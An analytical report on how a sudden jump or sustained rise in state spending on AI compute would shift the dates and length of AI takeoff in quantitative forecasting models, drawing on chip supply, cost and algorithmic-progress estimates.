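# How much a sudden rise in state spending changes AI takeoff in quantitative models

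## What takeoff models measure and how state spending enters them

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a modest part of human intellectual work to doing all of it, or doing it better than any person. Researchers use quantitative models to estimate when that period will begin and how long it will last. Computing power is central to these models because more of it makes AI systems more capable, and money can buy it. A government that funded AI the way governments have funded munitions in wartime could greatly increase spending on it in a short time.

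In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend conditional questions, such as how projected timelines change under different investment scenarios. Takeoff models can be used to answer such questions about state spending, but the spending must first be expressed as a change in the models' existing inputs, because none of the three main models includes a government.

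### Two ways to time a takeoff

Takeoff length is the calendar time between two stated AI milestones, which are chosen by convention, and a shorter length means a faster takeoff. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. Cognitive tasks are the parts of work that people could do remotely or that depend on the human brain, and Davidson weights each by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could adapt to it within a year if they made it a priority. To automate a task, AI must be able to perform it, and there must be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the work now.

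Davidson concedes that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI could pass 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. At 20% it could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. His simulations give a median takeoff length of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. Measuring takeoff by tasks in hardware and software research instead of the whole economy raises the median in the same simulations to 4.3 years, largely because AI may start to automate research sooner.

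The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff by milestones inside an AI company. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts takeoff at the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. Takeoff ends at either top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which surpasses the best humans by twice the margin by which they surpass the median professional. With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose in December 2025, the model gave a 26%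 chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in less than three years.

Davidson's model and this one measure takeoff length over different periods. Davidson's takeoff may start some time before the Automated Coder appears, which is when this model's takeoff starts. Government money that arrives in a given year can therefore fall within Davidson's takeoff but before the start of this one, and its measured effect on length will then differ even if the two models are otherwise the same.

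### Compute and logarithmic returns

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI laboratory uses. Researchers count the work done in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations. A laboratory divides its compute among activities such as running experiments, training new models and serving customers.

Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Effective compute takes account of this: it is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. In Davidson's example, one FLOP spent with the software of 2025 may be worth ten spent with the software of 2020. For the largest training run in the world he writes:

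effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. State money raises the third factor directly, but it can raise the other two only by paying for research into algorithms and chips, which takes longer.

The numbers are so large that modellers count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks takes 10³² effective FLOP, and training AI that can perform all of them takes 10³⁶. He calls this four-OOM difference the effective FLOP gap.

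Returns to compute are logarithmic when multiplying compute by a given factor always raises capability by the same amount. Suppose a capability score rises by 10 points per order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, and a training run of 10²⁶ effective FLOP produces a model that scores 100. A run of 10²⁷ then produces a model that scores 110, and a run of 10²⁸ one that scores 120. The second step takes ten times as much additional compute as the first to gain the same 10 points. A doubling is about 0.3 OOM, so it adds about 3 points from any starting level, whether it comes from twice as many chips or from algorithms that are twice as efficient.

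The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Project's model includes this relation. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points. This assumption is a choice about how to set up the scale rather than an empirical finding, and the forecasters call the idea that a single quantity of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Even so, most of the models' implications for a burst of spending depend on some version of the assumption.

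### Jumps and growth rates, dates and lengths

A government can raise spending on AI computing in two ways that are easy to confuse. A spending jump multiplies spending once by some factor *m*, after which it grows at its former rate. A growth-rate rise leaves today's spending unchanged but makes it grow faster every year. On a logarithmic chart, the jump shifts the spending line up, while the growth-rate rise makes it steeper. For example, if spending is growing by 50% a year, a government could double it once or make it double every year. Annual spending under the second policy would match that under the first after about 2.4 years and exceed it after that.

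Davidson mostly works with growth rates. He guesses that annual spending on hardware research will grow at about 17% once investors take AI seriously, up from roughly 4 or 5% recently. He also finds it plausible that this spending would more than double in one quick step and then grow more slowly. That would improve chips sooner, but he doubts that the research sector could use so much money productively.

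Extra spending can have a date effect, which is how much earlier a milestone arrives, and a length effect, which is how much the time between two milestones changes. For example, a forecast might put the start of takeoff in January 2030 and its end in January 2033. If extra money brings both forward by six months, the date effect is six months and the length effect is zero. If it brings the start forward by six months and the end by twelve, takeoff also becomes six months shorter. Money that first takes effect after the start can move only the end, so its date effect on the end equals its length effect.

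The dates and length of takeoff can even move in opposite directions. Davidson notes that a smaller effective FLOP gap sometimes makes takeoff shorter and its end later. Spending could do the reverse. Developers can enlarge a training run quickly by giving it a bigger share of the world's chips, but only until that share reaches its limit. A state that used up this room before takeoff began would bring the first milestone forward and leave less room for training runs to grow rapidly afterwards.

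### The main models

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) estimates takeoff length by simulating software, hardware, spending and economic output together as AI automates a growing part of research and the economy. The research group Epoch AI wrote the code and describes a public version, in which anyone can change the inputs, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025) to study the economic effects of automation. In the model, investment increases effective compute, more compute lets AI take over more tasks, and this automation raises economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. When Epoch AI announced the model, it advised users to treat the results as a qualitative description of the dynamics, not as precise predictions.

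The AI Futures Model, first published in December 2025, forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive and how fast AI will progress afterwards. It tracks a leading AI company whose software progress depends on human researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model in August 2026 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, adding an explicit simulation of the leading company's training run.

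That revision has since become outdated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI itself. Even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given this a less than 4% chance. In November 2026 they forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. On that forecast, there is very little time for new public money to take effect before AI research is fully automated.

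Uncertainty about the dates is often greater than any plausible effect of spending. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with eight, and notes that a single parameter of the larger model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A spending effect of some months would be undetectable in a comparison of two independent forecasts. To find it, a modeller has to run one model twice, changing only the spending, and take the difference.

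### Turning a government into model inputs

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending speeds up at a "wake-up", the moment when investors and governments grasp AI's potential. Davidson estimates an overall rate of growth in spending but does not model who pays, leaving open whether the money comes from AI companies' revenues or outside investors.

*GATE* has a decision-maker, which economists call a social planner. It divides the whole economy's resources between consumption and investment to maximise the value of a representative household's consumption over time, and it does not represent a government. Epoch AI's modellers use a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about market structure, and they say that others could extend the model to study taxes and subsidies.

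The AI Futures Model takes the leading company's compute over time as an outside input, and policy changes that input. So far, its makers have mainly used this to study restraint. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that shifting compute away from capability research from January 2027, with a 15% cap, would delay the intelligence explosion, the phase of rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. A surge in state spending would change the same input in the opposite direction.

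*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a smaller takeoff model that does include a public authority. This regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe by moving compute among capability research, safety research and customers. It reallocates compute that laboratories already have and does not buy chips.

To study state mobilisation, then, a modeller must decide which inputs it would change and by how much.

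| What the government does | Input that changes | Form of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a large amount of compute once | Level of spending | A spending jump |
| Commits itself before private investors would | Date of the wake-up | A growth-rate rise that starts sooner |
| Enlarges its AI budget faster year after year | Growth of spending | A growth-rate rise |
| Accepts that AI will take more of national income | Cap on spending | No change until spending reaches the old cap, then further growth |
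| Pools existing chips in one project | Leading project's share of the world's chips | A jump for that project, with no change in the world total |

Pooling existing chips in one project costs the least and could happen the fastest. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. If China did pool them, a Chinese project could grow several times larger without new chips. As of August 2026, the AI Futures Project saw no sign that the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects.

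A modeller who adds state spending to a takeoff model also has to check how much of it the baseline already includes. Davidson based his growth rates after the wake-up partly on the wartime expansion of munitions production and on American defence and space research after the Second World War. His rates therefore already include some state mobilisation, and adding a full government programme on top may count that mobilisation twice.

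Gan's model of competing laboratories is simple enough to show in full how a spending jump changes takeoff time. Compute doubles every six months regardless of what the laboratories do, and the passage from the Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. At any given level of capability, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for research. Gan calculates that halving the research share of compute would lengthen the passage to 22.1 months. If a government instead doubled all compute on the day the Automated Coder arrived (a spending jump with *m* = 2), the same equation gives a passage of about 14.4 months. Doubling compute shortens the passage by only a fifth, partly because of the square root and partly because a faster laboratory reaches each level earlier, when regular growth has added less compute. Gan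 assumes the square root rather than measuring it, and the calculation also assumes that the new chips are available immediately.

Other models give different figures, and in some of them the state's contribution could soon stop mattering. Additional chips may add little if AI can keep improving its own software at an accelerating pace on a fixed stock of chips, known as a software intelligence explosion. But they may remain valuable throughout takeoff if research still has to wait for experiments. The questions are therefore how far a jump in state spending moves the dates of the milestones and the time between them, and whether its effect fades as AI takes over AI research.

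## From money to compute: what a state spending jump can buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how much compute a US national AI project could assemble. They assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI chips and spend as large a share of GDP as it had on major research programmes in the twentieth century. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion a year in 2025 terms. NASA's budget peaked at 0.8% during the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the larger figure and assumed that spending would stay at that level for three years.

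### From a dollar to a training run

In their arithmetic, about 80 cents of each dollar goes on hardware and the rest on other costs. At 2025 prices, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performed about 22 billion 16-bit operations per second for each dollar of its cost, so 80 cents bought 17.6 billion. The chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which raises the figure to 35.2 billion. In practice, a training run gets only about 40% of the chip's theoretical speed. This leaves about 14 billion useful operations per second, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations over a 100-day run.

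Later dollars buy more, because Berg and Ho expect the performance that a dollar buys to improve 1.3-fold a year. Spending in the second year therefore counts 1.3 times as much as in the first, and in the third year 1.69 times. Added together, three years of spending buy 3.99 times as much as the first year alone:

training compute = $244 billion × 3.99 × 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

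Berg and Ho also used a second method, projecting Nvidia's sales forward and estimating how many of the chips would be in the United States. This gave a national stock equivalent to 27 million H100s. A 100-day run on all of them would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline estimate, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the results of the two methods. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times the largest run known in mid-2025. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 500-fold increase takes four and a half years, so the project would be roughly two years ahead of trend.

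The 80% share for hardware looks a little high. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Google put about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking and the rest into data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion, or about 68%, going to computing hardware. With either share, the first method gives about 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which hardly changes the conclusion.

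The two-year gain comes mainly from gathering many companies' chips in one organisation and using an unusually large share of them for a single run. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year is about what American companies were on course to spend on Nvidia hardware anyway, which they project at an average of $230 billion. They estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Their calculation therefore mostly describes the pooling of chips, whereas a spending jump would add $244 billion a year to what companies spend.

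Berg and Ho calculate that a cluster of 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. They do not expect the need for power to delay the project for long, because developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders ahead of others, to direct equipment and power to one site.

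But 7.4 GW may be too low. That many chips would draw about 38 GW in the H100 servers of 2025. Berg and Ho reach 7.4 GW by assuming that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and by applying a utilisation rate of 0.4, but a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed may draw more than 40% of its full power. Epoch AI's later cost figure of $44 billion per gigawatt also suggests a higher number, since three years of spending at $244 billion a year would pay for nearly 17 GW of servers.

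Berg and Ho note that a government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, and that the same war could cut off the supply. They also acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the price increases that so much extra demand could cause. Finally, developers scale up in steps, with experiments and trial runs that must be done in sequence, so a laboratory that suddenly received a thousand times more compute could not use all of it immediately. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than OpenAI expected.

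The end-of-2027 date was for a project that began in 2025. Three years of spending that started in January 2027 instead would run to the end of 2029.

### The trillion-dollar cluster

*IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, describes a larger scenario, in which the largest training clusters keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year. The largest cluster of 2026 has about a million H100-equivalents, draws 1 GW and costs tens of billions of dollars. The largest in 2028 is ten times bigger. By 2030 a single cluster has 100 million H100-equivalents, costs more than $1 trillion and needs over 20% of current US electricity production. Aschenbrenner expected total investment in AI to double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $8 trillion in 2030.

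So far these rough extrapolations have held up well. Epoch AI expected the most powerful data centre of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and total investment is higher than Aschenbrenner projected.

In *IV. The Project*, a companion essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028 and that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He does not separate this money from the trend in private investment. He projects that existing growth will lead to a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030, and suggests that building it may take a national consortium. In a takeoff model, the state in this scenario would mostly keep growth going after it has become too expensive for companies. A modeller who added the government's trillions to Aschenbrenner's investment path would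 probably count them twice.

### How large a jump $244 billion is now

When returns to compute are logarithmic, what counts is the ratio of new spending to old, so the same sum has less effect on a larger base. The base has grown very quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and gets as much as $828 billion. That is about 2.7% of American GDP, more than three times Apollo's peak share. Adding $244 billion gives

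*m* = (828 + 244) / 828 ≈ 1.29

or about 0.11 OOM. Against the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected in 2025, the same programme would have roughly doubled spending. If investment reaches $1 trillion in 2027, as several banks expect, *m* falls to 1.24.

The $828 billion is only an approximate base, but none of the alternatives considered here brings the ratio *m* near two. The total includes spending on things other than AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon invested in the third quarter, Fitzgerald attributes $51.1 billion to its cloud business. If three-quarters of the total were for AI, *m* would be 1.39. The total also leaves out every other company in the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment located in the United States at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Adding an Apollo-sized programme of 0.8% of GDP would make *m* about 1.57.

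The following table uses the $828 billion base and assumes that prices do not change.

| Public spending per year | Share of US GDP | *m* | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Manhattan Project's peak share) | 0.4% | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| $244 billion (Apollo's peak share) | 0.8% | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| $828 billion | 2.7% | 2 | 0.30 |
| $7.5 trillion | 24% | 10 | 1 |
| $82 trillion | 270% | 100 | 2 |

Scenarios often involve tenfold or hundredfold increases. A government could conceivably finance a tenfold jump in a total war, since the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP during the Second World War, according to Aschenbrenner. No government could finance a hundredfold jump from today's base. Increases of that size, such as Berg and Ho's 500-fold larger training run, combine public money with years of private growth, better chips and consolidation.

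The ratio can be much larger if the money goes to a single project. Amazon has the largest investment budget of the five, at $220 billion, and $244 billion given to Amazon alone would more than double it. A model that tracks the leading company's compute, as the AI Futures Model does, could therefore show a much larger effect than a model of total spending.

Two further adjustments reduce *m*. First, laboratories compute with all their chips, including those bought in earlier years. If purchases have been doubling every year, this year's are about half of the accumulated stock, so buying 29% more enlarges the stock by only about 15% by the end of the year. Second, the state's spending has to grow as fast as private spending to keep the same proportional effect, and a programme fixed at $244 billion a year would not. Between January and July 2026, the four largest spenders raised their combined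 plans by roughly $80 billion to $100 billion.

Private investment could also shrink. Four of the five companies spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and worries about this contributed to a fall of over $1 trillion in the value of technology shares at the end of October. If companies cut their investment by $244 billion, a government programme of the same size would only return total investment to its previous level.

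### Higher prices and displaced buyers

These ratios are in dollars, and the supply of AI chips cannot grow as fast as a budget. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and many of its competitors. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that "customer demand has outstripped what we can supply" (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reported shortages in the two most advanced manufacturing processes and in CoWoS, the packaging step that joins processors to their memory. TSMC was dividing its limited capacity among its customers. In October the company said that demand still exceeded supply, even after taking power supplies and its customers' finances into account, and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박 2026), a Korean report on that announcement,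 adds that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by single-digit percentages a year.

A simple calculation shows what this does to a spending jump. Suppose that a 1% rise in the price of chips leads manufacturers to produce *e*% more of them. Spending is price times quantity, so when total spending rises by a factor *m*, the number of chips rises by only

*m*^(*e* / (1 + *e*))

If *e* is zero, manufacturers cannot produce more chips at any price, and the whole jump goes into higher prices. If *e* is 1, a tenfold jump in spending yields 3.2 times as many chips, and a 1.29-fold jump yields 1.14 times as many. In the short run *e* is probably well below 1, and it rises as manufacturers build new plants. A takeoff model that converts dollars into chips at a fixed or falling price leaves out this effect, so entering the full *m* exaggerates what sudden spending can do.

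Memory chip prices are already rising in this way. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its investment plan from $200 billion to $220 billion because memory had become more expensive. The extra 10% did not buy a matching increase in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

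When the supply of chips is fixed, any chips the government buys must come from other buyers. If it spent $244 billion out of a total of $1,072 billion, it would get 23% of the chips, and companies that kept their budgets unchanged would get 23% fewer than before. The world's AI compute would stay the same, so the spending would have no effect in a model that tracks total compute, though it could still help a national project overtake its competitors.

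Renting existing data centres would have the same result and be cheaper at first. In Epoch AI's cost model, a large data centre costs its owner about $8.5 million per megawatt each year. If owners charged only that, $244 billion would rent nearly 29 GW for a year, compared with buying 5.5 GW of new servers. Since companies already use the existing data centres, the government would mainly be outbidding them.

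Total AI compute does rise if the displaced buyers wanted chips for something other than AI. Such buyers are already being displaced. Rising memory prices weakened demand for personal computers and smartphones in early 2026, according to VectorShift's summary of TSMC's results. Smartphones still brought in 26% of TSMC's revenue, so AI could take over more of its capacity. But manufacturers cannot simply switch every production line to AI, and packaging is more specialised than the chips themselves. In 2024 Aschenbrenner saw plenty of room for AI to take a larger share, because it then used less than a tenth of TSMC's most advanced production. Much of that room may be gone by the time a new public programme starts ordering chips.

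### How long new supply takes

Packaging is the quickest source of new supply. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that packaging equipment takes seven to nine months or more to deliver. TSMC was already expanding this capacity quickly without public money, so an extra order would wait behind existing ones.

Data centres take longer. Epoch AI found that the largest American sites needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, though the shortest time is xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building begins to operate 150 days after it gets its roof, once workers have installed and connected the servers. Ordinary projects often wait for electricity. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that in most of the United States it takes 18 to 24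 months to build the shell of a data centre, but the average wait for power is four years. Even buyers with ample funds face delays. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in providing capacity.

Developers can shorten the wait for power by installing generators on site, though CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes these as far more expensive per unit than large power plants connected to the grid. They still have good reason to do so. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A government in a hurry would also install generators on site, spending part of its $244 billion on getting power sooner instead of on chips.

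Chip plants take the longest. SemiWiki reports that Wei told analysts a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". The wait after an announcement can be shorter. TSMC announced an additional plant in Tainan on its October call with investors, and volume production there is due to start in the first half of 2028, less than two years later, according to a Chinese account of the call (张, *台积电法说会*). A large programme would need many plants. Aschenbrenner estimated that making hundreds of millions of AI chips a year would require dozens of them at about $20 billion each, and that the total would be over $1 trillion with memory, packaging and networking included.

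Suppliers may also be reluctant to expand for a sudden surge in demand. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* observes that the makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear earn low margins on factories that take decades to pay for themselves, and that earlier booms have left them with unused capacity. A government could reduce this reluctance more effectively than a company can, by guaranteeing purchases for 10 or 20 years. This would raise *e* in the calculation above, but only after the new factories opened.

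The larger a programme is, the more of it depends on the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* describes how developers once rented small amounts of compute, then had to buy chips by the tens of thousands, and now need new data centres and chip plants. Davidson's model accounts for part of this by limiting how fast chip production can grow. If a government committed its money in January 2027, it could take existing chips from their current users within that year. Most of the new gigawatt-scale sites would open between 2028 and mid-2030. On Wei's figures, new plants would produce their first chips in 2029 or 2030 and reach full production between 2030 and the start of 2032.

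## How far a jump moves dates when returns are logarithmic

Once new chips are running, the time they save depends on how much they multiply the available compute and how fast that compute was already growing. If effective compute is growing steadily, multiplying it by *m* puts developers where they would otherwise have been months or years later. Every remaining milestone then arrives earlier by that amount.

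### The formula and its inputs

Let *Q* be effective compute today and *N* the amount that a milestone needs. Each year the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by *g*. Without extra money, the milestone arrives after

*T* = ln(*N* / *Q*) / *g*

years. If a jump multiplies effective compute by *m* today, the milestone arrives after

*T*′ = ln(*N* / *mQ*) / *g* = *T* − ln(*m*) / *g*

The jump therefore brings the milestone forward by ln(*m*)/*g*. This does not depend on *N*, so people who disagree about whether a milestone takes 10³⁴ or 10³⁸ effective FLOP can still agree on how much time a tenfold jump would save, as long as the jump is too small to reach the milestone by itself. Because of the logarithm, a hundredfold jump saves only twice as much time as a tenfold one.

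Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Together these rates make effective compute grow 17.5-fold a year, and *g* is the sum of their natural logarithms, 1.61 and 1.25, or about 2.86.

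How much time a jump saves also depends on whether more compute leads to better algorithms, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. If algorithms keep improving at their old pace, the jump saves ln(*m*)/2.86 years. If algorithmic progress responds fully, the jump also brings forward the algorithms that later compute would have produced. It then saves ln(*m*)/1.61 years, which is the number of years of compute growth that developers skip.

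| Jump in compute (*m*) | Time gained if algorithms do not respond | Time gained if they respond fully |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 months | 2.0 months |
| 2 | 2.9 months | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 9.7 months | 17 months |
| 100 | 19 months | 34 months |

An Apollo-sized programme on top of 2026 investment would be close to the top row of the table, with a gain of one to two months if chip prices stay the same. If chip supply rises only in proportion to price, all the gains in the table halve, and the programme's falls to between two weeks and a month. The two-year lead that Berg and Ho estimated for a national project corresponds to a training run about 16 times larger than the trend, most of it from pooling existing chips.

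The growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year for training compute, so a tenfold jump would gain 1.3 to 1.7 years if algorithms respond fully. The estimate for algorithms is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, so the gain without any response could be 5 to 12 months.

Growth in training compute may also slow soon, in which case a jump would move dates further. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months by around 2027, and longer runs than that aren't worthwhile. The top laboratories' compute has also been growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI notes that once these laboratories hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more directly on how fast manufacturers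 produce chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew only that fast, a tenfold jump would save 2.5 years, assuming a full response from algorithms.

### How far algorithms respond

Whitfill and colleagues describe algorithmic progress with an equation that economists use for research in general:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

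Here *A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *E* is experiment compute. The exponent *λ* determines how much additional experiments speed up research, and *β* determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When *E* grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate.

A permanent *m*-fold jump in all research compute eventually raises *A* by a factor of *m*^(*λ*/*β*). Effective compute then rises by *m*^(1 + *λ*/*β*) in total. But its ordinary growth rate is also 1 + *λ*/*β* times that of compute, written *g_C*, so the factor cancels:

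(1 + *λ*/*β*) ln(*m*) / ((1 + *λ*/*β*) *g_C*) = ln(*m*) / *g_C*

The full response in the table assumes that experiment compute is the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, who at OpenAI account for about two-thirds of the combined weight of the two inputs. A government can buy chips much faster than it can train researchers. With the paper's figures for OpenAI, a tenfold jump in compute with no added staff would eventually double algorithmic efficiency and bring milestones forward by about 13 months.

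The response also takes time, with a half-life that Whitfill and colleagues put on the order of months. They leave this delay out of their forecasts, but it matters for milestones that are close. If *λ* is 1, a tenfold jump makes a milestone that was three years away arrive 17 months sooner, and one that was a year away only 11 months sooner.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. A developer that suddenly had more compute would benefit more from them as soon as it trained a larger model, so part of the effect of a spending jump may not require new research.

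### Why timing decides the effect on takeoff length

A tenfold jump in spending brings later dates forward by 9.7 months when algorithms do not respond to it. If takeoff would otherwise run from January 2030 to January 2033, a jump in January 2028 moves the start to March 2029 and the end to March 2032, so takeoff still lasts three years. A jump in January 2031 comes after takeoff has started, so it moves only the end, again to March 2032, and takeoff lasts two years and two months.

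Takeoff ends on the same date in both cases, but it is faster when the government spends the money three years later, because the early jump also brings forward the start of takeoff. A government that only wanted to reach the final milestone sooner would be indifferent between the two spending dates, while one that wanted society to have time to adapt during takeoff would prefer the earlier date.

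A jump shortly before takeoff has an intermediate effect. If it comes in July 2029, only six months before takeoff would otherwise start, takeoff starts immediately, six months early, and ends the full 9.7 months early, so it is 3.7 months shorter. Similarly, a jump in the last few months of takeoff can save no more than the time left.

This rule is only approximate because algorithms respond with a delay. With *λ* = 1, a tenfold jump one year before a two-year takeoff would bring the start forward by 11 months and the end by 17, making takeoff about half a year shorter. The jump would have to come several years before the start to leave the length almost unchanged.

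### Surges and faster growth

These results hold only if the jump in spending lasts. If a government buys many chips in one year and then stops, compute rises above trend and then returns to it. The computing power of the chips bought each year grows 2.5-fold annually, so the latest year's purchases make up about 60% of the accumulated total, if no chips wear out. Doubling purchases for a single year therefore leaves 60% more compute at the end of that year, 24% more a year later and less than 10% more after two years. At 2.5-fold annual growth, those gains are equivalent to leads of about six months, three months and one month.

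A surge mainly brings forward milestones that developers reach during it or soon afterwards. If it ends just as takeoff begins, takeoff can start several months earlier but end at almost the same time, so it lasts longer. Algorithms discovered with the extra compute remain available after the chips no longer matter. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, even this lead fades, because researchers would have found equally good algorithms a little later anyway.

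The effect of a growth-rate rise, by contrast, builds up over time. If *g* rises to *g* + *d*, the wait for each milestone shrinks by the fraction *d*/(*g* + *d*). For example, if training compute grew tenfold a year instead of fivefold and algorithms responded fully, every wait would be 30% shorter. A milestone one year away would arrive 3.6 months earlier, and one five years away would arrive 18 months earlier. A three-year takeoff that had not yet begun would last 2.1 years. Unlike a jump, a growth-rate rise shortens takeoff even when the rise begins long before the first milestone.

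For milestones less than about four years and nine months away, a single tenfold jump would save more time than making compute grow tenfold a year. No government could pay for that growth for long. Training costs already rise 3.5-fold a year. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, tenfold annual growth in compute would require spending to rise nearly sevenfold a year.

A government could more plausibly prevent growth from slowing when private investors reach their limits. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues forecast gives an idea of how much time that might save.

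### What a slowdown in compute would cost

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* and the efficiency of algorithms:

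*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

They place no restriction on *F* at first, except that it must be smooth. Let *γ* be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of research compute

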